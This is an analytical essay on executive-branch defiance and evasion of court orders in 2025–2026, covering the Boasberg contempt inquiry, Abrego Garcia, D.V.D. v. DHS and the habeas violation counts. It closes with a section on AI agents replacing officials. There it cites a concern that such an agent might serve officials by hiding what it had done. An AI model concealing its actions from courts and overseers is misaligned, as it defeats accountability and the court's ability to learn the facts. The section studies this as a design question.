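Ensign's part is harder to judge. He attended the Friday meeting, where Just Security reports that Bove said one or more planes would leave over the weekend. If so, Ensign had at least a partial answer when Boasberg asked about the next 48 hours, and "I don't know" was misleading, though he might have been unsure whether the plan still stood after the morning's order. He seems to have told the truth after the recess when he said he had no details, because Homeland Security apparently did not tell the lawyers on the case the status of the flights until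 6.50 p.m. No court has found that Ensign lied.

Childs thought the sworn statements contradicted the government's claim in March that it did not know its clients' plans. Judge Neomi Rao, who wrote the majority opinion, saw no conflict because the lawyers who advised Noem were not the ones who appeared in court. Rao is right on that narrow point. But an administration can keep a judge uninformed without anyone lying if its senior lawyers know a plan and the lawyer it sends to court does not.

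### The government's defence

The defence starts with the word "remove" in the written order, which ordinarily means to move people from one place to another. The Alien Enemies Act refers to removal "out of the territory of the United States", and immigration law generally treats a deportation as complete once the person has left the country. On this reading, officials could not "remove" the men after the order appeared at 7.25 p.m., because the men had already left. As far as the record shows, no one else left under the proclamation after that.

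Two other documents from the same day support this reading. Boasberg's morning order had expressly forbidden removal "from the United States", and an official would expect "removal" to mean the same thing in the evening order. The detainees' lawyers had also made separate requests for an order not to remove people and an order to return anyone already removed but still in American custody. Rao pointed out in the D.C. Circuit majority opinion that the written order granted the first request and did not address the second.

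The government argued that the order Boasberg spoke at 6.45 did not bind it until he put it in writing. Judge Justin Walker, who voted with Rao, accepted that the spoken order was binding at once, but noted that Boasberg had promised a written one "so you don't have to race to write it down". Walker took this to mean that the written order would replace the spoken one and contain everything officials needed to know. Nobody got off a plane in the forty minutes between the two, so on his account the government obeyed each order while it was in force. He also corrected the common news report that Boasberg had insisted the planes turn around in the air. Boasberg had offered the alternative of keeping the men on board.

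Katsas suggested that Boasberg had good reasons to leave the spoken command out. A court might have no power to bring suspected members of a terrorist organisation into the country, or to stop the government from handing over prisoners who were already on another country's soil. Katsas compared an order to turn planes around with a single justice's order in 1973 to stop bombing Cambodia, which the rest of the Supreme Court set aside within hours. He also noted that Boasberg had described his own order in two ways. At the hearing the judge said that the men "need to be returned to the United States", but in April he wrote that his order had only prevented their transfer into foreign custody. Katsas reasoned that officials could hardly be criminally liable for choosing the wrong interpretation.

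That reasoning relies on the rule that no one can be convicted of criminal contempt unless the order was clear and reasonably specific, with any ambiguity resolved in favour of the accused. Katsas thought the rule especially important because in contempt cases a single judge may issue the order, decide who violated it and set the punishment. On 15 March officials also had to interpret the order in a few hours, without a transcript, during an operation involving two foreign governments.

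The Supreme Court vacated the order on 7 April 2025. It held, five to four, that the men should have filed habeas corpus petitions in Texas, where the government was holding them. Katsas considered it unsettled whether a court can punish someone for disobeying an injunction that it had no jurisdiction to issue. Rao knew of no case in which a judge had sought to punish an executive official for violating an order that the Supreme Court had since vacated.

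### The replies

The written order opens with the words "As discussed in today's hearing", which Childs read as carrying forward the spoken instructions. It also covers "noncitizens in U.S. custody", a definition Boasberg wrote to replace the one the detainees' lawyers had proposed. The men on the planes met that definition, so the order applied to them, although this does not settle what officials had to do with them.

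Boasberg's remarks at the hearing largely settle the question. He said he was acting at once because flights were leaving, and he told Ensign that if a plane had already landed and let its passengers off, he had no jurisdiction to require their return. So he was distinguishing men still in American custody from men already handed over, regardless of whose airspace they were in. Ensign did not object, and a minute later he described the government as "now under a TRO", meaning a temporary restraining order. If Walker is right, Boasberg withdrew protection from the people whose flights had prompted the order half an hour after the hearing, without telling anyone. Judge Cornelia Pillard, who dissented in the first D.C. Circuit ruling, did not think any reasonable person could have believed that.

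Childs also argued that "removing" describes an action still in progress and so covered men in mid-flight. This grammatical distinction is too fine to matter much in a criminal case.

A better argument came from the government's own lawyers, who told the same trial court in another case on 10 March, five days before the flights, that a removal is not complete until the person lawfully enters another country. Katsas answered that most precedents go the other way. He may be right, but officials who held the lawyers' view on 10 March had little basis for treating the opposite view as obvious five days later.

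Reuveni sent his three evening emails before the written order appeared, so they show only how the government's lawyers understood the spoken order, and Walker largely agrees with that understanding. The Sunday email is more damaging because Reuveni sent it more than twelve hours after the written order and still thought that letting the men off the planes would violate the injunction.

Any official who was unsure could have asked. The department's lawyers had been emailing Boasberg's chambers all day and could expect a quick reply, and the planes' stop in Honduras allowed time for one. Lederman thinks that Blanche and Bove did not ask because they knew what the answer would be, and that they avoided consulting their own litigators for the same reason. At best, he suggests, they noticed that the judge had accidentally left something out and took advantage of it. Neither man has testified,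 so this is Lederman's inference about their motives. But acting on a doubtful reading when they could have resolved the doubt in ten minutes is at least consistent with evasion.

The Supreme Court's ruling came three weeks after the handover, too late to excuse it. Boasberg relied on the rule from *Walker v. City of Birmingham* that people must obey a court order until a court overturns it, and added that the justices had faulted the form and place of the lawsuit, not his jurisdiction over the subject. All nine justices also agreed that the government must give people notice and a chance to go to court before deporting them under the act, neither of which the men on the planes had received.

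The two sides are partly answering different questions. Someone who had missed the hearing could well read the written order as the government does. But Bove, by his own account, knew what the judge had said at the hearing.

### Probable cause and the first appeal

Boasberg began asking about the flights on Monday 17 March. The government would not say how many planes had left. It offered more details in a private filing, then asked for a delay and missed the extended deadline. On 24 March it invoked the state secrets privilege, which protects information whose disclosure would harm national security.

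On 16 April Boasberg found probable cause for criminal contempt. He would drop the matter if the government took back custody of the men so that they could challenge their deportation. Otherwise the government had to identify the officials who had decided not to stop the handover. He would then ask the Justice Department to prosecute, and appoint a private lawyer if it refused.

The government chose neither option and appealed. In July, while the appeal was pending, El Salvador sent the men to Venezuela in a prisoner exchange, so the first option largely lost its purpose.

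On 8 August a D.C. Circuit panel vacated Boasberg's order. Katsas and Rao formed the majority but gave different reasons. Katsas considered the March order too ambiguous to support a prosecution and would have ended the inquiry. Rao objected that Boasberg was using the threat of prosecution to make the government comply with an order the Supreme Court had already cancelled. She wrote that whether to pursue criminal contempt as a punishment was "a choice left to the district court".

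The panel had issued a writ of mandamus, which is supposed to be available only when the right to it is "clear and indisputable". Pillard doubted that the right was so clear, since the two judges in the majority disagreed on the grounds for it. She added that ambiguity is an ordinary defence, which an accused official could raise at trial and again on appeal. The government had expressly declined to raise Rao's objection.

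On 14 November the full court refused to rehear the case, but six of its judges, in three separate statements, indicated that Boasberg could continue.

### One name and two witnesses

Boasberg resumed his inquiry within days. The government named Noem as the person responsible, and it submitted the sworn statements from her and the three lawyers in response to a further order. On 8 December he ordered Reuveni and Ensign to testify.

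He wanted their evidence because criminal contempt has to be wilful. An official who believes her lawyers' advice that an order allows something may not have meant to disobey it. Noem could therefore point to the advice. Mazzara could say he had consulted the Justice Department's leadership. Blanche and Bove could say they had only given an opinion and that Noem had made the decision. Ensign did not take part in the decision, and Reuveni advised against it. The officers who walked the men off the planes were following the secretary's instructions and may never have seen the order.

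Each of these excuses is defensible by itself, but together they could leave nobody to blame for a broken order unless a judge can find out what each person told the next. Privilege conceals the most important part of those exchanges, the advice. Government lawyers had used a similar division of responsibility in earlier disputes over who answers for an agency's disobedience, but that disobedience usually resulted from a slow bureaucracy, whereas here five or six people dealt with a single question in one evening.

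The government went back to the appeals court, which blocked the hearings and on 14 April 2026 ordered Boasberg to end the inquiry. Rao now adopted Katsas's argument that the March order was too unclear for criminal contempt, which removed the choice she had left to Boasberg in August. She also held that he needed no more facts, because he had said he only had to identify the responsible official and he now had Noem's name. In her view, questioning lawyers about how the executive had made a national security decision would intrude on another branch of government, especially because Boasberg planned to let the detainees' lawyers take part.

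The last objection has some merit, because the detainees' lawyers were still suing for the men's return and could have used the hearing to gather material for their own case. Boasberg could have addressed this concern by asking the questions himself.

Childs thought the rest of the ruling put Boasberg in a nearly impossible position. In August the D.C. Circuit had thrown out his findings of fact, so he had to make new ones before he could refer anyone for prosecution. Now it had forbidden him to gather the evidence he needed for them. She compared the ruling to dismissing an indictment before anybody had been charged, and warned that other litigants would also try to stop inquiries at the outset by offering their own reading of an order. She also doubted that the government deserved an exceptional remedy given how it had treated Boasberg in March.

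### Before the full court

The full court agreed to reconsider and heard three hours of argument on 29 September 2026. The government's lawyer, Brett Shumate, called the inquiry "unlawful, unnecessary and futile", according to the Associated Press' *Appeals court weighs fate of judge's contempt probe* (2026). He argued that investigating crimes is a job for prosecutors. Judge Patricia Millett asked whether trial judges may decide if people have committed contempt in front of them. Shumate said the judge loses the authority to investigate, and Millett replied that he had not answered her question.

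Lederman argues that Shumate's position misunderstands contempt. A grand jury or prosecutor brings the charge in an ordinary case, but in a contempt case based on conduct outside the courtroom, the judge begins the trial by issuing a notice that states the essential facts, and the prosecutor presents the case. If that is correct, Boasberg has to learn the facts before he can decide whether to charge anyone. Rao had accepted that a judge may do some limited fact-finding before a referral, so the disagreement is partly about how much fact-finding is enough.

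The dispute is also about how many people the inquiry can reach. Law360 reported that the government told the judges Boasberg had no authority to involve anyone besides Noem. If they agreed, Noem, who had legal advice to rely on, would be the only possible defendant, and the lawyers who gave the advice would be protected. Bove is now a federal appeals judge. Blanche was acting attorney general by June 2026, so he led the department that would receive any referral. In Litman (2026), *Crucial Hearing on Team Trump's Contempt for the Rule of Law*, one of twelve former Justice Department officials who had signed a brief supporting Boasberg described the question more simply as whether the judge may keep asking if the administration knowingly defied him.

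Many of the judges sounded sceptical of the government, and the Associated Press thought they might let Boasberg proceed. They did not say when they would rule, and no decision has been reported since. Even if Boasberg won completely, there might be no trial, since the president could pardon anyone Boasberg charged. Lederman, despite his criticism, is unsure that a trial would be wise. He thinks Boasberg already has enough evidence to write an opinion explaining what happened and who was responsible, without calling another witness.

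## Other deportation and detention orders, 2025–2026

Kilmar Abrego Garcia, a Maryland resident, was among the men flown to the Salvadoran prison in March 2025. The government admitted it had no right to send him there, but lawyers argued for months about what it had to do to correct the mistake. By the following winter, judges were finding hundreds of violations of their orders. Most were less dramatic than a wrongful deportation. They included late reports, missed bond hearings and the release of a man in Texas when the judge had ordered his release in Minnesota. It was often hard to tell whether officials had refused to obey orders, had found ways around them or could not keep up with how many there were.

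### Abrego Garcia and the word "facilitate"

In 2019 an immigration judge forbade Abrego Garcia's removal to El Salvador, his native country, because he would probably face persecution there. His removal there on 15 March 2025 was therefore illegal, but it did not defy a court, because immigration judges work for the Justice Department. The question of defiance arose on 4 April, when Judge Paula Xinis of the federal trial court in Maryland ordered the government to "facilitate and effectuate" his return by the end of 7 April.

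The government asked the Supreme Court to cancel the order. It admitted an "administrative error" but argued that American courts could do nothing for a deportee once he had crossed the border. It also alleged that Abrego Garcia belonged to the gang MS-13, which he denied. In *Noem v. Abrego Garcia* (2025), issued on 10 April, the justices agreed that Xinis could require the government to "facilitate" his release from Salvadoran custody. They found the word "effectuate" in her order unclear and thought it might exceed her authority. They asked her to clarify it with due regard for the executive's conduct of foreign affairs, and told the government to be ready to share what it could about the steps it was taking. Her deadline passed while the application was pending, and the Court did not set a new one.

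Justice Sotomayor, joined by two colleagues, agreed that the government had to give Abrego Garcia the legal process it had denied him. She added that the government's argument about the border implied that it could deport and imprison anyone, including American citizens, if it acted before a court could intervene.

Effectuating the return would have required El Salvador's consent, which a judge in Maryland cannot order, while facilitating it required only American effort. The Court did not say how much effort. Officials might comply by sending a plane, making one telephone call or agreeing not to stop Abrego Garcia at the airport. The administration's lawyers argued for something close to the last of these, telling Xinis that officials only had to remove obstacles on the American side. In mid-April she held off on contempt proceedings but let Abrego Garcia's lawyers seek evidence of what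 officials had done. Later that month President Trump said that he "could" get Abrego Garcia back, which made it harder to blame El Salvador for the delay.

The administration flew him home in June 2025, eight weeks after the Supreme Court's order, to face criminal charges in Tennessee. It has since threatened to deport him again, according to *The Trump Justice Department Is Way Too Comfortable Violating Court Orders* (2026), an article in Balls and Strikes, a legal commentary site strongly critical of the administration.

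A deported person may not come back even when the government complies with an order to facilitate the return. Judge Richard Stearns in Massachusetts ordered officials to facilitate the return of Any Lucia Lopez Belloza, but she declined the flight because she feared they would detain and deport her again. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, Stearns then dismissed her case, holding that any civil contempt had ended when the government complied.

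### Reuveni refuses to sign

On 31 March 2025 an Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) official admitted under oath that the agency had known about the 2019 order and had removed Abrego Garcia through an oversight. Erez Reuveni, whose emails on the night of the flights had urged compliance, was by then supervising more than a hundred Justice Department lawyers. He took the case himself to spare his junior colleagues. His account comes from the Government Accountability Project's *Protected Whistleblower Disclosure of Erez Reuveni* (2025), the complaint his lawyers filed that June.

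Reuveni expected the government to bring Abrego Garcia back, as it had usually done after such mistakes. He says his superiors instead told him to stop asking other departments for facts, to make no requests of El Salvador and to argue only that the court lacked jurisdiction. On 4 April he made that argument to Xinis but also told her, "The facts are conceded," according to Law & Crime.

Minutes after the hearing, Drew Ensign emailed Reuveni and told him to call. On the phone, Ensign asked why he had not argued that Abrego Garcia was a terrorist and had therefore lost his protection. Ensign soon called back with similar questions and said the White House had prompted them. Reuveni answered that the argument was not in the government's brief, that he had no evidence for it, and that the law did not let officials cancel the protection that way. A draft appeal circulated that evening included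 the argument.

At about 1.20 a.m. Reuveni's supervisor told him that signing such briefs was part of the job he had accepted. Reuveni replied, "I didn't sign up to lie." Another lawyer signed, and the department filed the brief at 1.41. Less than seven hours later Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche put Reuveni on leave for failing to follow a directive and failing to "zealously advocate" for the United States. The department dismissed him on 11 April.

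It is unclear whether Reuveni lost his job for the concession or for the refusal. Blanche's letter is more consistent with the refusal, but Trump said publicly that the lawyer who called the removal a mistake "should not have said that". The concession was a weak reason to dismiss him, because the government repeated it to the Supreme Court on 7 April, while Reuveni was on leave. A senior Homeland Security official had also privately called the removal an administrative error, according to a New York Times report cited in the complaint. Reuveni has appealed against his dismissal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' cases.

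Refusing to sign delayed the brief by perhaps twenty minutes. Richardson and Ruckelshaus had at least kept Nixon waiting until the evening.

### D.V.D. v. DHS

Reuveni had been in a similar dispute a week earlier. On 28 March 2025 Judge Brian Murphy, a federal trial judge in Massachusetts, restricted deportations to "third countries", meaning countries other than the one named in a person's immigration case. Before deporting anyone to a third country, officials had to give the person written notice and a chance to claim a risk of torture there. The order applied nationwide to everyone facing such a deportation.

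After an injunction, government lawyers normally write guidance on what officers may still do, and the agency sends it out. Homeland Security's lawyers drafted guidance on Murphy's order, but Reuveni alleges that the Justice Department's leadership held it back and that officers in the field never received it. Meanwhile, the Justice Department was asking an appeals court to suspend the order, arguing that it applied nationwide. Reuveni delayed that request past midnight, until two senior officials assured him that they also read the order as applying nationwide.

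On 29 March a flight took seventeen men from Texas to the American base at Guantánamo Bay, and the next day the military flew them to El Salvador. The Defense Department's acting general counsel told Reuveni that he had not known about Murphy's order. Reuveni's superiors then told him to stop emailing agencies about compliance and to call them instead.

If Reuveni's account is right, senior officials exploited the notice requirement for injunctions by leaving the flights to people who did not know about the order. According to Law Dork, Murphy later made clear that Homeland Security could not use the Defense Department to get around the injunction that replaced his first order.

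Reuveni's account has not been tested at trial, and senators disagree about it. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Summary of Documents Substantiating Erez Reuveni’s Whistleblower Disclosure* (2025), prepared by its Democratic minority, presents his texts and emails as proof of failed attempts to secure compliance in three cases. Sen. Chuck Grassley's office, replying for the Republican majority, argued that telling lawyers to avoid an unfavourable order is different from telling them to ignore one. That argument answers Reuveni's claim about the meeting before the March flights better than his claim about Murphy's case, because Murphy had already issued his order.

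In May the government put eight men on a plane bound for South Sudan, a country at risk of civil war, with less than a day's notice. Only one of them was South Sudanese. On 21 May Murphy found that this violated his injunction but put off deciding whether it was also contempt. He let officials hold the required interviews abroad, and they kept the men at an American base in Djibouti.

The Supreme Court suspended the injunction on 23 June without giving reasons. Sotomayor, Kagan and Jackson dissented. Sotomayor pointed out that the government had twice violated orders in the case and was now asking for relief that courts may refuse to litigants who misbehave. She thought granting it would weaken respect for courts. Murphy believed his separate order about the eight men still stood, but on 3 July the Court said he could not enforce it. Kagan, who had dissented in June, agreed because a trial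 judge cannot enforce an order that the Supreme Court has suspended. The men arrived in South Sudan within days.

Like the Birmingham ministers, the government disobeyed an order before challenging it, but unlike them it won a suspension. The suspension did not make the earlier violation lawful, but it left Murphy with little to enforce. Lawfare's *The Chaos and Cruelty of DVD v. DHS* describes the case as part of a pattern of delay, "hyper-technical interpretations" and professed confusion that stopped short of openly defying the Supreme Court.

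### Why there were so many orders

In July 2025 ICE declared in a memo that nearly every immigrant without permanent legal residence had to stay in detention while the government tried to deport them. Many of them could previously have asked an immigration judge for release on bond. In September the Board of Immigration Appeals, part of the Justice Department, adopted the same reading of the law. Detainees seeking release now usually had to file a habeas corpus petition in federal court.

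Fewer than 500 detained immigrants filed such habeas petitions in 2024, but 13,184 cases were active on 2 February 2026, according to Law360's *Habeas Cases Flood Courts After Immigrant Detention Shift*. By March, Mother Jones (2026) counted 22,800 lawsuits. According to a Reuters review it cited, as many as 400 judges had rejected the government's interpretation of the law in some 4,400 cases.

The administration kept applying that reading to people who had not yet sued. This practice, called nonacquiescence, violates no judgment, but it had rarely involved so many people in jail. Each of them needed a separate lawsuit and order, often with a deadline of a few days, and the number of orders made it easier for an overworked office to miss one.

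### Counting violations in Minnesota and New Jersey

The best-documented count began with a detainee named in court papers as Juan T.R. The government did not answer his petition by 12 January 2026. Chief Judge Patrick Schiltz of Minnesota ordered a bond hearing, but the government neither held it nor released Juan. Schiltz then told the acting director of ICE, Todd Lyons, to come to court in person and explain. The government released Juan, and Schiltz cancelled Lyons's appearance.

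On 28 January Schiltz published a list of 96 orders that ICE had violated in 74 Minnesota cases, warning that busy judges had compiled it in a hurry. Daniel Rosen, the U.S. attorney in Minnesota, emailed him to say that the list was "far beyond the pale of accuracy". One of Rosen's lawyers had checked the first twelve cases on the list, which Rosen called a "statistically strong sample". One was a duplicate, and in eight of the other eleven ICE had released people on time.

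Schiltz asked every judge to recheck the cases, then had his own clerks check the judges' work. He reported the results in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Supplemental Order* (2026), dated 26 February. The January list had wrongly included some violations and missed others, and the corrected total was 97 violated orders in 66 cases. He added 113 violated orders in 77 further cases, mostly from after the January list, for a total of 210 orders in 143 cases.

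Rosen was right that the list contained errors, but his sample overstated how many. It was not random, and it suggested that more than half the cases involved no violation, whereas the recheck removed a net eight of the 74. Even his own summary included two late releases, a missed interim step and a late report. He was mainly asking whether people were released on time, while Schiltz was counting every order that ICE had disobeyed. That count gives little indication of how serious each violation was.

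In New Jersey, Judge Michael Farbiarz ordered officials to keep a detainee in the state, but they moved him out. Farbiarz then told prosecutors to review every similar petition since early December and list each violated order, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Jordan Fox, who was leading the U.S. attorney's office, found 56 violations in 547 cases, or roughly one for every ten. One violation was a deportation to Peru that a judge had forbidden, according to the ABA Journal's *DOJ admits to violating dozens of immigration-related court orders in this state*.

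New Jersey's rate is the most useful because the count started from all the petitions, not from known complaints. The rate is probably too low, though. Law & Crime reported that another judge there, Zahid Quraishi, counted 72 violated orders, and a third judge called the government's list incomplete.

Pompilio and Wittes (2026), in *Three Hundred Habeas Cases in Which the Government Has Defied Court Orders*, gathered cases from twenty judicial districts. They used press reports, the two official lists and computer programs written with the AI model Claude to search court dockets, and people then reviewed every case. Minnesota accounted for 199 of the 300 cases and New Jersey for 57, partly because those two districts had published lists. A case could fall into several categories:

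- In 143, officials failed to file something a judge had ordered, sometimes by only a few hours.
- In 110, they released a detainee late or failed to confirm the release.
- In 50, they attached conditions to a release, such as an ankle monitor, that the order did not allow.
- In 49, they moved a detainee out of the district despite an order, and in another 49 they failed to return property.
- In eight, they deported someone whom a judge had ordered them not to remove.

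Just Security's *The “Presumption of Regularity” in Trump Administration Litigation* gives a much higher figure of at least 740 habeas cases with noncompliance. None of these totals can be used to calculate a national rate of noncompliance, because nobody has checked all the petitions.

The government nearly always complied with judges' orders in the end. On 23 January a Minnesota judge ordered ICE to release Alberto Castaneda Mondragon, who was in a hospital with a fractured skull, strapped to the bed and guarded by agents. The government missed the deadline to confirm his release. On 28 January the judge threatened to begin contempt proceedings if it did not comply within an hour, and its replies that day apparently satisfied him. Pompilio and Wittes found that judges often made such threats but rarely held anyone in contempt, and that in most cases nobody identified the official responsible.

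### The young asylum seekers in Maryland

A settlement approved in 2024 bars ICE from deporting people who came to the United States alone as children and are waiting for a decision on their asylum claims. It covers between 70,000 and 75,000 people.

Until March 2026 the government had acknowledged at most a dozen wrongful deportations. Then an asylum officer testified to Judge Stephanie Gallagher that the number was in the "low 100s", and that the agency's lawyers had known for three or four weeks. Gallagher asked whether government lawyers had broken their duty to be honest with the court. "It was news to DOJ trial counsel, too," one of them answered, according to Talking Points Memo's *Judge Orders DOJ to Get Answers On Wrongful Deportations*. The lawyers in court had known less than their client, as in the dispute over the March 2025 flights.

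On 29 July, after five days of hearings, Gallagher held the Department of Homeland Security and two of its agencies in civil contempt (U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland, *Order*, 2026). The government argued that it had acted in good faith and had tried to bring some people back. Gallagher replied that later good faith "does not undo the violation", as quoted in Law360's *DHS ICE Held In Contempt Over Asylum Seeker Deportations* (2026). The National Immigration Project's *Federal Court Finds DHS in Contempt Over Removals of Young Asylum Seekers* (2026) reports that she required ICE to check its own records before each removal, and that in some cases those records had already shown that it could not deport the person. Gallagher refused a separate request to order the return of one group member, known as E.M.P.

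ICE wrongly deported E.L.A., a 19-year-old Salvadoran, twice. It first sent him to El Salvador in March. He came back on 7 August, reported to immigration officers and spent the next few weeks in detention. ICE deported him a second time on 1 September, although a psychological evaluation for his asylum claim was still pending. The government's lawyers put the mistake down to poor communication, according to Raw Story's *Trump's own appointee holds his admin in contempt* (2026).

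On 25 September Gallagher found that this violated three of her orders and again held the government in contempt. *Trump-appointed judge again holds admin in contempt over deportation* (Lotz, 2026) describes the ruling as the latest clash over removals that judges had forbidden. Gallagher ordered officials to return E.L.A., give back his belongings and leave him in the country until they had decided his asylum claim or the settlement expired. She also required them to give five business days' notice, with legal reasons, before trying to remove him again. She imposed no fine, and his lawyers had not asked for one. Talking Points Memo's *Judge Finds Trump Admin in Contempt of Court Again for Wrongful Deportation* notes that they had asked for his release, which she did not order. Her opinion was sealed, so it was not clear whether she accepted the government's explanation.

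By then, court filings showed that the government had deported at least 107 people from the group before a decision on their asylum claims, according to Gazeta News' *Juíza considera governo Trump em desacato após deportação de solicitante de asilo* (2026). The government had confirmed that 54 of them belonged to the protected group and classed the other 53 as possible members.

### Two rearrests

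Nain Vasquez Gonzalez spent more than three years in immigration detention before a federal appeals court found that his detention had become unconstitutionally long. On 26 June 2026, about two months after his release, agents in Pennsylvania arrested him again and held him for about eleven hours. He says they mistook him for someone else and would not look at his identification. The government said that he resembled a man agents were looking for and that they had used facial-recognition software.

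When Magistrate Judge Maureen Kelly tried to find out what had happened, officials were slow to name the arresting officer and never produced the body-camera recording she had ordered. One officer said his camera's battery was flat. On 26 October Kelly held Attorney General Blanche, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin and the head of ICE's Philadelphia office in civil contempt and ordered them to pay Gonzalez's legal fees and related costs, according to African American News & Issues. Nothing reported about the case suggests that Blanche or Mullin had heard of Gonzalez when agents arrested him, but the order made them answer, as heads of their departments, for the missing information.

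The next day in Colorado, ICE deliberately rearrested Ramon Quintero Alvarez, who had lived in the United States for more than thirty years. Judge Charlotte Sweeney had ordered his release after the government failed to contest his petition in time. Officers gave him his belongings, let him walk out to a public area, and arrested him again moments later.

Nichole Black, an assistant director of the local ICE office, testified that she had instructions to rearrest certain people whom judges had ordered released. She knew about Sweeney's order and believed that releasing someone briefly satisfied it. Her acting director, Nathan Rasper, said that officials thought an immigration statute still allowed the arrests. There were about eighteen such cases. By the time he testified on 9 November, ICE had dropped the practice and told staff to release the people it had rearrested.

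Sweeney ruled on 18 November that Black and the other officials had been in contempt until 9 November, but she imposed no penalty because the contempt had ended. These details come from RadarOnline's *Trump's ICE Caught Defying Federal Judge as Ruling Exposes Secretive Rearrest Policy* (2026), a tabloid report that quotes the ruling at length but does not identify who gave Black her instructions.

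### Defiance, evasion and incapacity

The government never told a judge in these cases that it was free to disobey. If it defied any order, it did so covertly, and the strongest candidate is the 29 March 2025 flight in D.V.D. If senior officials understood Murphy's order and deliberately kept it from their officers, they refused to obey it, whatever they later said about confusion. But this rests on Reuveni's account, and Murphy made no contempt finding about that flight or the South Sudan flight.

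The Colorado rearrests were evasion. Officials released people because the judge had ordered it, then defeated the purpose of the order by arresting them again. Black's explanation has some merit, because a release order does not protect a person from every future arrest. If Quintero Alvarez had committed a crime the following week, officers could have detained him. Sweeney rejected the explanation because nothing had changed between the release and the rearrest. The weeks of inaction over Abrego Garcia are closer to delay, which the vague verb in the court's order made easier.

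Most of the violations in Minnesota and New Jersey seem to have come from an inability to comply, as officers moved detainees between states faster than lawyers could tell them about new orders. The Setonian reported that Fox blamed "logistical delays" for seventeen forbidden transfers and called her office's violations unintentional. Farbiarz praised her candour but ordered her to explain how the government would comply fully. Quraishi also accepted that the violations were unintentional but called their number appalling.

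Schiltz did not think the government had made every reasonable effort to comply, because it sent 3,000 agents to Minnesota without preparing for the lawsuits that were bound to follow. The government chose how many people to arrest, and an agency that cannot carry out the resulting court orders can make fewer arrests. Pompilio and Wittes add that excuses such as miscommunication become less believable when the same ones appear in hundreds of cases. Repetition is still weak evidence of a plan, since an overloaded office also repeats its mistakes.

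Judge Jason Pulliam in Texas, another Trump appointee, accepted on 2 December that officials had not meant to violate his order against deporting Pedro Alexander Mendez-Lainez, whom they had sent to Honduras. They said they had thought they could remove him once he lost his immigration appeal. Pulliam called the explanation "weak and self-serving" but made no contempt finding. He would have lifted the order if they had asked. According to The Daily Beast's *Trump Judge Condemns ICE Over ‘Unimaginable’ Failures*, he warned that repeated mistakes could eventually persuade a court that officials were knowingly ignoring judges.

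In the Pennsylvania case, Kelly wrote that officials had either tried to hide the facts of Gonzalez's arrest or were unable to keep records, work their equipment and follow instructions. She did not decide which was true, and did not need to, because the contempt was civil.

### What officers and government lawyers did

The officers in these cases mostly did what their superiors told them, and some never learned that a court had ordered something different. Black is a rare example of a local official who described her instructions under oath. Two hearings, five days apart, were enough to establish what the policy was and that it had ended. ICE's managers seem to have responded more to having to explain themselves in person than to written orders, as they had when Lyons was summoned in January. Judges increasingly demanded explanations from officials. A New York Times analysis cited by Balls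 and Strikes counted at least 35 orders between August 2025 and late February 2026 that required government lawyers or other officials to explain why they should not be held in contempt.

Judges often learned of violations from government lawyers. Fox listed her own office's failures, and the trial lawyers in Maryland had reported wrongful removals as they learned of them. In Minnesota, Schiltz thanked Ana Voss, a lawyer in the civil division who, without enough staff, had "struggled mightily" to get ICE to obey court orders. Voss and many of her colleagues resigned. Schiltz blamed Rosen and his superiors for putting them in an "impossible position".

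Other lawyers have left over a particular instruction. In February 2025 Danielle Sassoon, the acting U.S. attorney in Manhattan, resigned rather than ask a judge to drop a corruption case against New York's mayor. No court had ordered her to continue the case. The Justice Department found other lawyers to sign the request as easily as it later found someone to sign in Reuveni's place.

The departures in Minnesota probably made compliance worse. Voss's job included passing judges' orders to ICE and pressing the agency to comply, and her resignation left fewer people to do that while petitions kept arriving. Short-staffed offices have borrowed lawyers from other offices, and judges have repeatedly asked them why the government keeps missing deadlines. One Minnesota judge held a Justice Department lawyer in contempt because ICE had not returned Rigoberto Soto Jimenez's identity documents. ICE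 had released him in Texas instead of Minnesota, and he spent the night in a shelter before his own lawyers flew him home.

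## AI systems in the place of subordinate officials

The executive branch has begun to hand officials' work to AI systems. In February 2025 the Washington Post quoted an official watching DOGE, the government's cost-cutting team, as saying its goal was "replacing the human workforce with machines". O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues cite the remark in *Law-Following AI* (2025) as a reason to settle now how such systems should respond to illegal instructions. In June 2026 President Trump told the national security agencies to make the most advanced models available to their staff "without delay" (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026).

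An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions, such as searching records and sending instructions, with little human supervision. An agent could do much of the work that officials do in a conflict between a president and a court, including reading the order, clearing a flight and drafting the report to the judge.

### What human officials supplied

Officials facing conflicting demands from a president and a court have done at least six things that affected whether the court's order worked. An AI agent would easily do some of these things, but would do others only if someone designed it to.

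- Notice of the order. Compliance has depended on lawyers making calls and sending emails. Software could receive each new docket entry within seconds, but only if the agency connected it to the docket.
- Delay. William Ruckelshaus offered to put off resigning for a week if Nixon would put off firing Archibald Cox. Erez Reuveni held back an appeal past midnight until his superiors told him how they read a judge's order. An AI agent would finish either task in minutes unless its designers had built in a pause.
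- Refusal. Elliot Richardson would not dismiss Cox. An agent built only to carry out instructions would have sent the letter.
- Resignation. Richardson's departure also told the country that something was wrong. Software cannot resign, and if an agency replaced a system that would not cooperate, people outside might never hear of it.
- Testimony. Nichole Black described ICE's rearrest instructions under oath. An AI agent's log could record every instruction, with the time and the name of whoever gave it, and would not depend on anyone's memory. But the government would hold the log and might claim that it was secret, or configure the system to keep none.
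- Exposure to punishment. Charles Sawyer came within two days of jail. A judge cannot jail or shame software, so any penalty has to fall on a person or an organisation.

### Who would answer for contempt

If a judge orders a prisoner's release and the AI agent that runs the prison keeps the cell locked, civil contempt would still work about as well as it does now. The order binds the agency and its head, and the judge can tell them to open the door by hand or stop using the system. She can fine them until they comply, if the appeals courts let her.

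Criminal contempt would be much harder to prove, because it requires a person who disobeyed wilfully. The official in charge might say that he never saw the order. The engineers might say that they configured the system months earlier, and the developer might say that it only supplied the model. In the dispute over the March 2025 flights, each official could already point to somebody else, and with an AI agent involved, they could all point to the agent as well.

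A judge could order officials to keep their AI agent within the law. O'Keefe and colleagues doubt that this would help much unless the agent is designed to follow injunctions. Otherwise, the agent would look for ways to serve the officials without exposing them to contempt of court, perhaps by hiding what it had done.

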